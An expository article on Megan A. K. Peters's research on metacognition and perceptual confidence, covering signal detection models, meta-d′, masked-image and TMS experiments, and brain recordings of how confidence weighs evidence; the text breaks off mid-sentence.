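# Megan A. K. Peters on metacognition and perceptual confidence

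## How confidence is measured, and why Peters studies it

Megan A. K. Peters is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies metacognition, the monitoring and evaluation of one's own mental processes. Most of Peters's work concerns a narrow case that researchers can measure in a laboratory. A person looks at something hard to see, decides what it is, and then reports how likely that decision is to be correct. Psychologists call this report a confidence judgment. Peters compares these judgments with people's accuracy and builds mathematical models of how the brain might produce them. The larger aim is to learn about subjective experience, meaning what it is like to see, feel or think something.

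### From combining the senses to judging them

Peters's doctoral research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was about perception and dealt little with confidence. The Stories of WiN profile *Dr. Megan Peters* describes her Bayesian models of how the brain combines signals from different senses. Such models weigh incoming evidence against prior expectations. One example is how heavy an object feels. People don't sense weight directly, so the brain combines feedback from the hand and arm with expectations based on the object's appearance. Peters's models described that combination mathematically.

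Such a model can be complete without any mention of experience, and this came to bother Peters. A self-driving car or a robot vacuum cleaner also combines signals from several sensors and finds its way around, but, as Peters told the profile's author, "There's nobody home." Peters wanted to know what separates processing information from experiencing it. In the abstract of a talk, UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Computations and Neural Correlates of Subjective Perceptual Experiences* (2019), Peters asked which computations give rise to experiences of brightness, colour or pain, and how different brain regions support them.

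That question led Peters to do postdoctoral research on metacognition at UCLA with the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Peters then started a laboratory at UC Riverside, moved it to UC Irvine in 2020, and arranged another move, to University College London, for 2026.

Confidence looked like a way to study consciousness because experimenters can check it. If someone reports seeing a vivid red, experimenters have nothing to score the report against, because the experience is private. A confidence judgment also reports something internal, but experimenters know whether the decision behind it was right, and over hundreds of trials they can measure how well confidence matches accuracy. In a 2020 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 073 Megan Peters*), Peters called metacognition a more tractable route to consciousness than some of the alternatives, and added that feeling sure of something is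 itself an experience, much as feeling hot is. She developed this into a research strategy in *Towards characterizing the canonical computations generating phenomenal experience* (Peters, 2021), hoping that the computations behind a feeling of confidence will reveal something about how the brain generates experience in general. Even if they do not, the measurements below would still be useful to psychologists.

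### Confidence, accuracy and experience

Peters likes to explain the difference between a perceptual decision and confidence in it with the example of a driver on a foggy road at night. The driver sees something ahead and decides that it is a car, not a deer or a tree. The driver's confidence is a judgment about that decision rather than about the road, and Peters defines metacognition by this inward direction. Confidence can also affect what people do next. A doctor who thinks an X-ray shows cancer may start treatment or order more tests, depending on how sure the doctor is.

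Confidence usually rises and falls with accuracy, but the two don't always match. In UCI School of Social Sciences' *UCI Experts On* (2023), Peters described a "metacognitive illusion", in which a driver feels certain of seeing well while the information reaching the brain is poor. Peters thinks this seldom happens in everyday life, though experimenters can produce it reliably.

Confidence also differs from experience. A driver may see a shape vividly and still have no idea what it is. Peters accepts that an engineer could give a robot vacuum cleaner something like metacognition, such as the ability to assess whether it has enough information to identify a staircase, without the machine experiencing anything. Lyyra (2019), in *Semantics for Subjective Measures of Perceptual Experience*, cites evidence that confidence can work independently of perceptual experience in people too. A confidence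 rating is therefore at best indirect evidence about experience, and how good that evidence is remains an open question.

A stronger stimulus tends to make people more accurate, more confident and more likely to report a clear experience. A brain signal that grows with reported clarity may therefore reflect better processing of the image rather than anything specific to experience. Separating these possibilities requires a model of how one internal signal could produce both a decision and a confidence judgment.

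### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory supplies that model, in which an observer decides by comparing a noisy internal signal with a cutoff. *Optimal Metacognitive Decision Strategies in Signal Detection Theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) sets out the standard version for a choice between two stimuli. Suppose that on each trial an observer sees a striped patch, tilted left or right equally often. The patch produces an internal signal x, a single number that favours "left" when it is low and "right" when it is high. Because of random noise, the same patch gives a different x each time it appears.

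Over many trials, the values of x for right-tilted patches follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean +d′/2 and standard deviation 1. The values for left-tilted patches follow the same curve, but with mean −d′/2. The distance between the two means, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the observer's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. Values of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to accuracies of 69%, 84% and 93%.

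The observer turns x into an answer using a criterion, the cutoff between the two responses. When both tilts are equally common and only accuracy matters, the best criterion is zero, which means answering "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative. An observer who earned more for correct "right" answers might sensibly lower the criterion and say "right" more often. That would change the answers but not d′, because the patches would be no easier to tell apart.

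The same x also determines how confident the observer ought to be. Since both tilts are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the odds that the patch tilted right equal to the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x:

exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) ÷ exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = exp(d′x)

When the squares are multiplied out, everything cancels except d′x. Odds of exp(d′x) to 1 are the same as a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d′x)). For a positive x the observer answers "right", and this is the chance that the answer is correct. For a negative x the observer answers "left", and by symmetry the chance is 1/(1 + exp(d′x)). One formula covers both cases:

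P(correct given x) = 1/(1 + exp(−d′|x|))

An ideal observer, one who makes the best possible use of the noisy signal, would report this probability. The sign of x determines the decision, and the distance of x from zero determines the confidence. With d′ = 1, a signal at zero warrants 50% confidence, a signal at distance 1 about 73%, and a signal at distance 2 about 88%. The ideal observer's average confidence over all trials is 69%, the same as its accuracy, so it is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

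### Two observers who see equally well

Participants in experiments often give a coarser answer than a probability. They may press one key for "confident" and another for "not confident", which means that each of them needs a further criterion, this time for how far x must lie from zero before it counts. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, use a distance of 1 as an illustration. Take one observer who follows that rule and a stricter one who waits for a distance of 2, and give both a d′ of 1. The model then yields these figures:

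| | Confident beyond 1 | Confident beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions correct | 69% | 69% |
| Trials called "confident" | 38% | 7% |
| "Confident" when correct | 45% | 10% |
| "Confident" when wrong | 22% | 2% |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The two observers receive signals of identical quality and make equally good decisions. They differ only in what each requires before using the word "confident". An experimenter who looked only at the ratings would probably conclude that the first observer had a much clearer view. This problem is called response bias, and it arises because a raw rating depends on both what a person perceives and where that person sets the criterion. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of someone who rates every trial as low confidence because of "an overly shy or humble personality".

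Telling people to use the correct criterion does not solve the problem, because no criterion is correct for every purpose. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters worked out the best criterion for several goals. If "confident" is to mean "at least 80% likely to be right", an observer with a d′ of 1 should set the criterion at a distance of about 1.4. If the goal is for the label to match the outcome as often as possible, the same observer should say "confident" on every trial, because every decision is more likely to be right than wrong, even though the experimenter would then learn nothing from the ratings.

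Reports of seeing have the same weakness. Someone who says "I didn't see it" may have had no experience of the image, or a faint one that fell below their own threshold for reporting it. Peters pointed out in the interview that researchers had raised this objection in the 1960s. She and Lau designed an experiment on masked images to get around it.

### Metacognitive sensitivity and meta-d′

Experimenters therefore want to measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's correct decisions from their errors, regardless of how readily that person says "confident". A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy is inadequate because, as the last row of the table shows, the stricter observer scores lower despite having no less information.

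Accuracy also affects metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone performing at chance, with a d′ of zero. Half of the answers are correct, but only by luck, so the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones, and metacognitive sensitivity must be zero too. More generally, people appear to have better insight into easy tasks than hard ones, so a fair comparison between people or conditions must account for differences in accuracy.

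Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′ to deal with both problems. The experimenter records how often a person is confident when correct and how often when wrong. The person's meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce that pattern. Both observers in the table have a meta-d′ of 1, since an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 could produce either column just by moving the confidence criterion.

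Because meta-d′ and d′ share a unit, dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is lost by the time the person judges the decision. In a 2014 chapter, Maniscalco and Lau showed how such a loss could occur by simulating ten million trials for an observer with a d′ of 2. The observer's decisions used x, but its confidence used a copy of x with extra noise added. The noise left d′ unchanged but reduced meta-d′ to 1.07, a loss of nearly half.

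In real experiments, too, when meta-d′ and d′ differ, meta-d′ is usually smaller. One possible reason is extra noise, perhaps because the brain forms confidence after the decision or in regions further along the processing pathway. But meta-d′ can exceed d′ when people under time pressure make hasty errors and notice many of them immediately.

Meta-d′ can be low because the evidence is noisy or because the confidence criterion drifts from trial to trial, and the cause cannot be determined from the value alone. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was meant to be independent of bias and task performance, but Fleming (2024) reports in *Metacognition and Confidence* that later studies have challenged whether it is. The ideal observer is also only a benchmark, and Peters's brain-recording experiment suggested that people use the evidence differently when judging their confidence than when making the decision.

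Peters's group has since tried another way to separate confidence from accuracy. Researchers usually compare two conditions in which people are equally accurate and see whether their confidence differs. Maniscalco, Castaneda and colleagues (2025), in *The relative psychometric function*, on which Peters is a senior author, consider this insufficient because "equally accurate" often means only that a statistical test failed to find a difference, and because the gap in confidence can grow, shrink or reverse depending on the accuracy level at which the experimenter matches the conditions.

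Their alternative measures accuracy and confidence over a wide range of stimulus strengths, giving a curve for each. The accuracy curve shows which stimulus strength produced a given level of accuracy, and the confidence curve shows how confident people were at that strength. Combining them gives confidence as a function of accuracy. In a trial run of the method, people judged clouds of moving dots that varied in density and in how consistently the dots moved together. The relation between accuracy and confidence changed with the density of the dots, so the same accuracy did not always come with the same confidence.

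## Do people know when they have seen a masked image?

Many psychologists believe that people can perceive something without being aware of it. In an 1884 experiment, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare slightly different pressures on a finger and rate what they felt from 0 to 3. The review *New methods, old questions* (2025) recounts that people were right more often than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. Researchers have since reported similar results with masking, which makes a brief image hard to see by showing another pattern just before or after it. The most striking cases are of blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can say which way an object is tilted while insisting that they see nothing.

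If healthy people could do the same, consciousness researchers could compare two conditions in which people were equally accurate but aware of the image in only one. Any difference in brain activity would then be harder to attribute to better processing of the image.

*Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) begins with an informal online survey of 87 colleagues. In it, 94% said they believed in subliminal processing, but 64% thought nobody had convincingly demonstrated it. Respondents who had published on the subject answered similarly (94% and 61%). Peters and Lau thought the doubts were justified, because most experiments relied on people saying "I didn't see it", which left the results open to response bias.

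### A bet between two decisions

They asked participants to make a comparison instead of asking "did you see it?", using a procedure they adapted from work by Pascal Mamassian and colleagues. On each trial, a participant watched two short sequences of images, called intervals. In one, a striped patch, tilted left or right, appeared between visual noise patterns, three before it and three after. The other interval had the same noise patterns but a blank screen in place of the patch. Each image lasted a few hundredths of a second, and the order of the two intervals varied at random.

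The participant then bet on the interval whose tilt they felt more confident of judging correctly. Finally, they reported a tilt for both intervals, including the blank one, where any answer was a guess. Participants didn't know about the blank, as Peters and Lau told them that both intervals contained a patch and that one might be harder to judge. They earned a point for a correct tilt and a point for a bet on a correct answer, and anyone who outscored the previous participant received an extra $10.

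The bet avoids the criterion problem because people don't have to decide how much evidence they need before calling themselves "confident". The two observers in the previous section differed only in their criteria, so they would choose the same signal if asked which of two was more convincing.

Nine people took part in Experiment 1. Each completed 2,600 trials over five hour-long sessions, with patches that ranged from nearly impossible to easy. Three of the nine returned for Experiment 2, which gave them more opportunity to bet well. They knew that one interval was blank, received feedback on their bets, and reported each tilt before betting, so they could also consider how quickly they had answered. The results were very similar, which suggests that neither the deception nor the order of the questions in Experiment 1 explains them.

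### What an ideal observer would do

Peters and Lau plotted how often people bet on the interval with the patch against how often they judged its tilt correctly. Unconscious perception would have appeared as a flat stretch in this graph, with accuracy rising above 50% while bets stayed at 50%. A person might then judge 60% of the tilts correctly and still be unable to tell those judgments from guesses about the interval with no patch.

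As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also seemed able to bet better than chance, so there was no sign of a flat stretch. But their bets lagged behind their accuracy. When they judged 75% of the tilts correctly, they bet on the patch only 69% of the time on average.

Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, warn against interpreting gaps like this one as partial unawareness, since thresholds can differ between two tasks simply because the tasks differ. Here the tilt judgment depends on noise in one interval, while the bet depends on noise in both. In the simple model of the previous section, pure noise lands more than one unit from the cutoff on about 32% of trials, so a blank interval will sometimes produce a stronger impression of tilt than a real patch.

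To find out how large the gap should be, Peters and Lau simulated an ideal observer. Each interval gives this observer two numbers, the evidence for a left tilt and the evidence for a right tilt. A left-tilted patch of strength c produces pairs scattered around (c, 0), a right-tilted patch produces pairs around (0, c), and a blank produces pairs around (0, 0). The noise in each number has a standard deviation of 1. Since the observer doesn't know c, it averages over all possible strengths to find the probability of each tilt S given the evidence d:

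p(S | d) = ∫ p(S, c | d) dc

It reports the more probable tilt, and that tilt's probability is its confidence. It then compares the two intervals:

D = log(confidence in the patch interval ÷ confidence in the blank interval)

If D is positive, the observer bets on the patch. This model observer showed a gap between bets and accuracy similar to that of people, and on average it accounted for 56.5% of the variance in each set of human data. To imitate someone partly unaware of the evidence, Peters and Lau added random noise to D after the tilt decision, which worsens the bets without changing the tilt judgments. As the noise increased, the average fit fell from 56.5% to 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9%.

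After getting the patch's tilt wrong, people bet on the patch only about half the time, even when it was fairly easy to see. If they had only been detecting that something had appeared, without assessing their judgment of its tilt, they should have favored the patch even after a wrong answer.

In 2016 Peters and Lau issued a *Correction* to the published figure, explaining that faulty code had distorted its plots of the model's behaviour. They had used different code to fit the model, so the human data and the measures of fit stayed the same. The correction also supplied the model's source code, which they had left out of the original.

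### How strong is the evidence?

The first draft reported only three participants. The reviewers, whose letter the journal *eLife* published, thought the method was among the best available for this question but that there was too little data for an unambiguous conclusion. They wanted at least twice as many participants to support the central claim that people bet above chance even when their accuracy was only 51%. Peters and Lau tested six more people, showed each person's results, and replaced their original statistical tests with the comparison between models.

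Nine people is a respectable sample for an experiment with thousands of trials each, but the claim is that an effect is missing, and the experiment could easily miss a small one. With the minimum of 200 trials at a contrast level, chance alone gives a person's betting rate a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so one person's results at that level can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of 55%. Pooling the nine people helps, provided any unawareness occurs at about the same accuracy in all of them.

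The model comparison is also less decisive than it first appears. The smallest amount of added noise barely changed the average fit, and it slightly improved the fit for three of the twelve sets of data. The noise also affects bets on easy patches. Confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1, so D can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is large enough to make many of those bets wrong. Some of the poorer fit may come from these easy trials, where nobody suspected that people were unaware of the patch. The experiment makes a large region of unconscious perception unlikely for these stimuli, but it can't exclude a narrow one near the threshold.

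### From confidence to experience

These results concern confidence, but Peters and Lau also inferred that people who can discriminate an image above chance probably have some conscious experience of it. That inference depends on their definition of awareness, which counts a person as aware of a patch if the person can tell by introspection whether they are making a decision about it or guessing about a blank screen. They acknowledge that this includes a hunch with no visual quality. A critic who thinks awareness requires seeing stripes, however faintly, can accept all the data and still reject the conclusion.

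In a control study they asked which interval looked more *visible*, and the results were similar. This makes it less likely that people relied on a purely non-visual hunch, but doesn't rule it out, because someone who saw nothing would still have to choose an interval and might follow a hunch. If unconscious information can guide a judgment of tilt, it could presumably guide a bet too.

There is also evidence that confidence and visibility differ. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* (2016) describes an experiment in which people judged the tilt of faint patterns and rated both on every trial. Since both ratings followed the same stimulus and the same decision, differences in accuracy couldn't explain why the two behaved differently. Their agreement in Peters and Lau's task therefore doesn't show that one can stand in for the other in other tasks.

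Peters defended a broad definition of awareness in *Does unconscious perception really exist?* (2017), a published debate with the psychologist Robert Kentridge and the philosophers Ian Phillips and Ned Block. Peters counted a stimulus as unconscious only if experiencing it is no different from experiencing its absence, and as perceived only if people can identify or discriminate it better than chance. Peters argued that whether the experience is specifically visual matters to someone studying visual qualities, but not to someone looking for the brain basis of awareness in general. Peters was more cautious than in the 2015 paper, concluding that unconscious perception of this kind is harder to produce than researchers had realised and noting that many techniques remained untried.

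Kentridge thought the test for perception was too strict. In an experiment by his group, a coloured disc appeared briefly in what looked like sunlight, followed by a ring that masked it in what looked like shadow. People had to name the ring's colour. They answered faster when the ring matched the disc's surface colour than when it only sent the same light to the eye, so their brains must have taken the change in lighting into account. But they could only guess when asked whether there had been a disc. Kentridge considered this unconscious perception of colour. By Peters's definition, people had not perceived the disc, because they could not report anything about it.

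Phillips objected that such effects may show only that a person's visual system responded to the image, not that the person perceived it. Many things make our pupils dilate, and we don't perceive all of them. But if perception requires that a person can use the information to tell stimuli apart, every case of unconscious perception will involve above-chance discrimination, and a sceptic can always suggest that it came from a faint experience the person didn't report. This is a good point, but if no possible result could count as unconscious perception, failing to find any is weak evidence against it. The two-interval procedure partly avoids this problem, because a flat stretch in the bets would have been hard to explain by people's unwillingness to report what they saw.

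Block tried to avoid the argument about thresholds. His main example was a patient, DF, who could see colours and textures but not shapes because of brain damage. She was nearly at chance when she had to describe the angle of a slot, yet she could post a card through it almost as accurately as a healthy person. Block concluded that she saw the slot consciously and its orientation unconsciously, and that most conscious perception contains unconscious parts like this. Phillips replied that the brain may steer the hand automatically, without the person perceiving the angle. In a later answer to the philosophers Berger and Mylopoulos, Phillips argued that researchers should assume by default that perception is always conscious. More data from masked patches would settle very little of this disagreement, because the four differ over what should count as perception.

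### Seeing something without seeing what it is

Block's example points to a weakness in the 2015 design. A person might notice that *something* appeared between the masks without being aware of its tilt. A blank comparison interval tests whether people can be unaware of the whole image, which is more than unconscious perception requires.

In *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020) therefore put a face in both intervals. Some researchers think that fearful faces can reach emotional circuits in the brain without passing through conscious vision, which made them a promising test for blindsight. One face was neutral and the other showed happiness or fear of varying strength. The 29 participants, recruited online, judged the emotion in each face and bet on one of their answers. Accuracy was 50% for the faintest expressions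 and rose to 61%, 70% and 90% as the expressions became stronger. Once again, when people could identify the emotion, they could also bet successfully.

*Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (Amerio, Michel and colleagues, 2024), which Peters co-authored, came closer to a positive result. Participants saw two vertical lines, one above the other, in each of two intervals. In one interval the upper line was slightly to the left or right of the lower one, and in the other the lines were aligned. Twelve people took part, though the analyses excluded some of them. When the lines appeared for just under a millisecond, with no mask, participants judged the direction of the offset correctly 55% of the time but picked the interval with the offset as the more visible one only 47% of the time.

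That looks like the flat stretch that was missing in 2015. But participants were still slightly more likely to pick the interval with the offset when they had judged its direction correctly, which suggests some access to the evidence. They also favoured the first interval, choosing the offset 58% of the time when it came first and 36% when it came second. So the forced choice removed the criterion for saying "seen" but introduced a different bias. When Amerio and colleagues fitted their models to easy and hard trials separately, the models needed much more added noise to fit the hard trials. This is better evidence of impaired access than an overall fit, although the advantage of the noisy models was small. The researchers considered the behavioural evidence inconclusive.

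They also describe a preprint by Elosegi and colleagues that did report unconscious perception with this kind of procedure. People saw streams of images and judged whether more of them showed living or nonliving things. They could do this without being aware of the feature they were judging. The 2015 generalisation that above-chance discrimination probably comes with experience now looks too broad if it covers every feature of an image. It is more plausible as a claim about noticing that an image was there.

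### Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex

Blindsight results from brain damage. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) imitates it more closely than masking does, because TMS disturbs activity in the cortex with a magnetic pulse, while masking changes what reaches the eye. In 2005 Tony Ro and colleagues reported that people could judge the tilt and colour of images that TMS had prevented them from consciously seeing. Critics suspected that people had seen the images faintly but used a strict criterion for saying so. Peters, Fesi and colleagues (2017), including Ro and Lau, tested this with the two-interval procedure in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection*.

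Fourteen people judged the tilt of a small bar in each of two intervals, then chose the interval in which the bar was more visible. In one interval, a pulse of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) reached the visual cortex about a tenth of a second after the bar appeared. The researchers asked about visibility because earlier work had suggested that, when accuracy was equal, masking could change visibility without changing confidence. As expected, TMS made the tilt harder to judge, reducing d′ by 1.11 on average.

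If people know that the pulse makes their vision noisier, they should trust the signal less and choose the stimulated interval less often. If they don't know, they should report clearer vision even though they see worse. Suppose the pulse doubles the spread of the signal. Pure noise then lands more than two units from the cutoff on 32% of trials instead of the usual 5%, and someone who still assumes normal noise will treat these extreme signals as strong evidence.

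The results favoured the second possibility, that people ignore the extra noise. When both intervals were blank, people chose the stimulated one as more visible 61% of the time. The researchers' model of a "metacognitively blind" observer, who ignores the extra noise, predicted 58%, and their model of an observer who allows for it predicted 43%. They also fitted a model in which the observer could allow for the noise to any degree from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and the best-fitting value was 0.04.

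The blank trials are weak evidence by themselves. Each person saw only about 13 of them in 646 trials, and the preference for the stimulated interval only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). When both intervals contained a bar and accuracy was equal, people chose the stimulated interval 52% of the time, which didn't differ significantly from either model's prediction. The main evidence for metacognitive blindness is that the ignorant model better fitted the pattern across all the trials.

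People might also have chosen the stimulated interval simply because they felt the pulse. The researchers checked this with pilot data from 13 people, for whom the coil had drifted off target and TMS hadn't reliably impaired vision. At the pulse timings that caused no impairment, these people showed no preference for the stimulated interval. TMS can also produce flashes of light, which people may have mistaken for the bar. The researchers thought such flashes were rare at the settings they used. The pilot data can't rule this out, because a coil that missed its target may have failed to cause flashes too.

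This wasn't blindsight, because blindsight patients report seeing less than they can discriminate, while these people reported seeing at least as well when they could discriminate less. Peters and colleagues nevertheless suggested that both effects occur because a person's internal model of their own vision no longer fits after a sudden change. Patients have years to correct such a model, so the researchers had to suppose that the brain damage also prevents the correction. Nobody has tested patients with this procedure. Ro has continued to describe the effect of TMS as blindsight, and Koenig and Ro (2019) write in *Dissociations of conscious and unconscious perception in TMS-induced blindsight* that stimulating the primary visual cortex reliably induces it.

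### Comparing reports at equal accuracy

Interpreting the choices in both experiments required a detailed model. In 2015 Peters and Lau had already suggested that it might be simpler to measure accuracy and subjective reports in two conditions and compare the curves. The relative psychometric function from the previous section does this. Applying it to visibility ratings with and without TMS would show whether the pulse always inflates visibility or does so only when vision is poor. The single figure of 52% at equal accuracy can't show this.

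The method doesn't need an ideal observer, but it returns to ratings, which depend on a person's criterion for calling something clear. Higher visibility ratings under TMS might reflect only a looser criterion. A forced choice between two intervals avoids this problem but requires a model of how often people should choose each interval.

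## Why confidence gives little weight to evidence against a decision

With masked images, people's bets came close to those of an ideal observer. Two years later, Peters, Thesen and colleagues published evidence that confidence departs from that ideal. *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain* (2017) describes their recordings of brain activity from epilepsy patients. They concluded that people weigh the evidence on both sides when deciding what they see, but rely mostly on the evidence for their own answer when judging how confident to be.

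### Two rules for confidence

Suppose a noisy image could show a face or a house. On one trial, a person's brain registers 6 units of evidence for a face and 4 for a house. On another, it registers 3 and 1. The person answers "face" both times.

Suppose the evidence for the chosen and rejected answers is 6 and 4 on one trial, and 3 and 1 on another. The balance-of-evidence rule subtracts the evidence for the rejected answer from the evidence for the chosen one. The difference is 2 on both trials, so the rule predicts equal confidence. The chosen-evidence rule uses only the evidence for the chosen answer, which is 6 on the first trial and 3 on the second, so it predicts more confidence on the first. In the simplest signal detection model, the balance-of-evidence rule is ideal because the chance of being right depends only on the difference.

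Psychologists already had behavioural evidence for the chosen-evidence rule. Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012), in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, had people judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting up or down, or which of two flickering patches was brighter. The displays fluctuated at random, so the researchers could work out which fluctuations had influenced each response. Extra upward motion and a lack of downward motion contributed about equally to an "up" answer. Confidence in that answer rose with extra upward motion but hardly depended on downward motion.

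Other experiments strengthened the evidence for both options at once. In a 2015 study, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau laid a left-tilted and a right-tilted grating over each other and asked people which had the higher contrast. When both contrasts were high, people were more confident but no more accurate. In the 2026 review *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev says dozens of experiments have found similar effects.

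In 2016, Maniscalco, Peters and Lau confirmed a counterintuitive prediction of the chosen-evidence rule, which says that confidence depends mainly on evidence for the chosen option. They kept one stimulus at a fixed contrast and varied the other. As the variable stimulus became stronger, people's decisions improved, but when they chose the fixed stimulus, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The rule explains this because people mistake a strong stimulus for the fixed one only when they have unusually strong false evidence for the fixed one, and that evidence also makes them confident in the mistake.

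These experiments controlled only what was on the screen. In the brain, the evidence for the rejected answer might have faded before people judged their confidence, or been available but unused. Peters and colleagues used brain recordings to find out which.

### Measuring face evidence and house evidence

Surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of six patients' brains to locate the source of their seizures. On each trial, a patient saw a degraded face or house for 16 milliseconds, then pressed one of four keys to report both an answer and high or low confidence in it. The patients averaged about 415 trials each and were right 81.0% of the time.

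The researchers focused on electrical activity between 80 and 120 cycles per second, which tends to follow the firing of nearby neurons. They used classifiers, programs that learn how much weight to give each measurement to tell two kinds of trial apart. They trained one classifier to predict the patient's decision and another to predict the patient's confidence, then tested both on trials not used in training.

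Classifiers could first predict decisions in at least half the patients 250 milliseconds after the image appeared, and confidence at 450 milliseconds. The average key press came at 1,136 milliseconds, so the classifiers were probably not just detecting finger movements. The evidence for the confidence figure is weak. The supplement from Peters and colleagues shows that confidence was predictable in three of the six patients during only one 50-millisecond window, and in fewer at all other times, while the decision classifier worked in all six patients during several windows.

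A third classifier learned to recognise which image was on the screen. The researchers sorted its measurements into those that favoured "face" and those that favoured "house". For each trial they then calculated:

face evidence = average of (size of weight × signal strength) over the face-favouring measurements

They calculated house evidence the same way from the other group. Because the two values came from different measurements, both could be high on the same trial, as in the example of 6 and 4.

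### What the recordings showed

To compare the rules, the researchers scored how well each predicted the patients' responses. For confidence, the score is the probability that the rule gives a higher value to a randomly chosen high-confidence trial than to a randomly chosen low-confidence one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Balance of both sides | One side alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the decision | 0.89 | 0.66 |
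| Predicting confidence | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Using both face and house evidence predicted decisions much better than using only one of them (averaged over face and house). Adding the evidence against the chosen answer to the evidence for it did not detectably improve predictions of confidence (P = 0.531). The difference between these two improvements, an interaction, was just significant (P = 0.046).

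A P value of 0.531 doesn't show that the improvement for confidence was zero. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.18. This interval excludes an improvement as large as the 0.24 for decisions, but not a moderate one. The data therefore better support saying that confidence "gives less weight to" evidence against a decision than saying that it "ignores" that evidence.

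Confidence might also be harder to predict from brain recordings, whichever rule people use. To address this possibility, Peters and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how well an ideal observer's accuracy and confidence could be predicted. In signal detection theory, the distance of the internal signal from the cutoff should predict both. They calculated the limit by treating the decision classifier's output as a noisy copy of that signal and estimating the noise from how often the classifier mispredicted decisions.

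Predictions of accuracy were not significantly below their ceiling (P = 0.173), but predictions of confidence were (P = 0.035). So the recordings seemed to contain the information needed to assess the decisions, but confidence did not follow it as an ideal observer's would. The researchers also checked whether confidence followed the decision signal after a delay and found no sign that it did. Extra noise between decision and confidence, of the kind that lowers meta-d′, could also put confidence below its ceiling. The analysis therefore counts against an ideal readout but does not distinguish the chosen-evidence rule from added noise.

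The last analysis compared the rules directly. The researchers gave each trial's face and house evidence to two simulated observers. One calculated the probability that its answer was correct from both values. The other asked only whether the evidence x looked more like the chosen category C or like nothing at all, N:

confidence = p(x | C)p(C) ÷ [p(x | C)p(C) + p(x | N)p(N)]

The chosen-evidence observer predicted the patients' confidence better in 72.8% of the simulations, where 50% would mean no difference. Running a simulation thousands of times doesn't add patients, so this result is less decisive than it may seem. Across the six patients, the overall advantage was not significant (P = 0.221), and with little simulated noise the two observers did about equally well.

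Electrode coverage was another limitation. Doctors placed the electrodes for medical reasons, and only 51 of the 874 usable ones were over the occipital lobe, where much visual processing takes place. One patient had just two there. Several areas that other researchers have linked to confidence, such as the orbitofrontal cortex, had few or no electrodes.

Two further checks supported the main result. Calculating the evidence a different way gave the same pattern, and electrodes that responded more to faces distinguished high from low confidence mainly when the patient had answered "face". But all the analyses used the same six people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate experiments would be.

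Independent evidence supports the idea that confidence involves partly separate brain activity. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, Balsdon and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people and found signals related to confidence that continued to follow the evidence after people had settled on a decision. But in the model that best described these people, decisions and confidence were based on the same noisy evidence, with more noise added for confidence, so separate brain activity doesn't necessarily mean that people discard evidence when judging their confidence.

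### Why the brain might work this way

Peters and colleagues suggested that the chosen-evidence rule saves effort, because keeping track of every rejected possibility after a decision takes memory and computation. People seem to drop rejected possibilities in other tasks too. In one experiment, people first judged which side of a reference line some dots were moving towards, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates suggested that they treated every direction on the rejected side as impossible.

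They also suggested that laboratory tasks are unusual, because outside the laboratory people rarely know that an object must be either a face or a house. They have to work out whether anything is there and, if so, what it is. An object that is easy to detect is usually easy to identify, so brain circuits that evolved for detection might also supply confidence. The formula above reflects this idea by comparing the chosen category with the possibility that nothing is there, rather than with the other category.

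Peters later helped propose a mechanism in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021). It relies on neurons that respond to competing options and can inhibit one another. A "face" neuron that is strongly inhibited by "house" neurons responds to roughly the difference between the face and house evidence, while a weakly inhibited one responds mainly to the face evidence. In the model, strongly inhibited neurons drive decisions and weakly inhibited ones drive confidence. This shows how a brain could weigh the evidence for both options when deciding, yet give little weight to the opposing evidence when judging confidence. But the researchers assigned these roles to the neurons themselves, so the model doesn't explain why a brain would be organised that way.

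### Is the bias rational?

Calling the bias a mistake assumes that the balance rule is best, but whether it is depends on how the evidence varies. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained artificial neural networks to classify images and to predict whether their own classifications were correct. Although the networks were not explicitly trained to favour the chosen answer, they became more confident when the evidence for both answers increased and accuracy stayed the same. They also reproduced the strange pattern from the 2016 experiment.

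Webb and colleagues traced this to the training images. Because the contrast varied, the evidence for a category varied more when that category was present than when it was absent. With two categories and this uneven spread, Bayes' rule gives, in a simple version:

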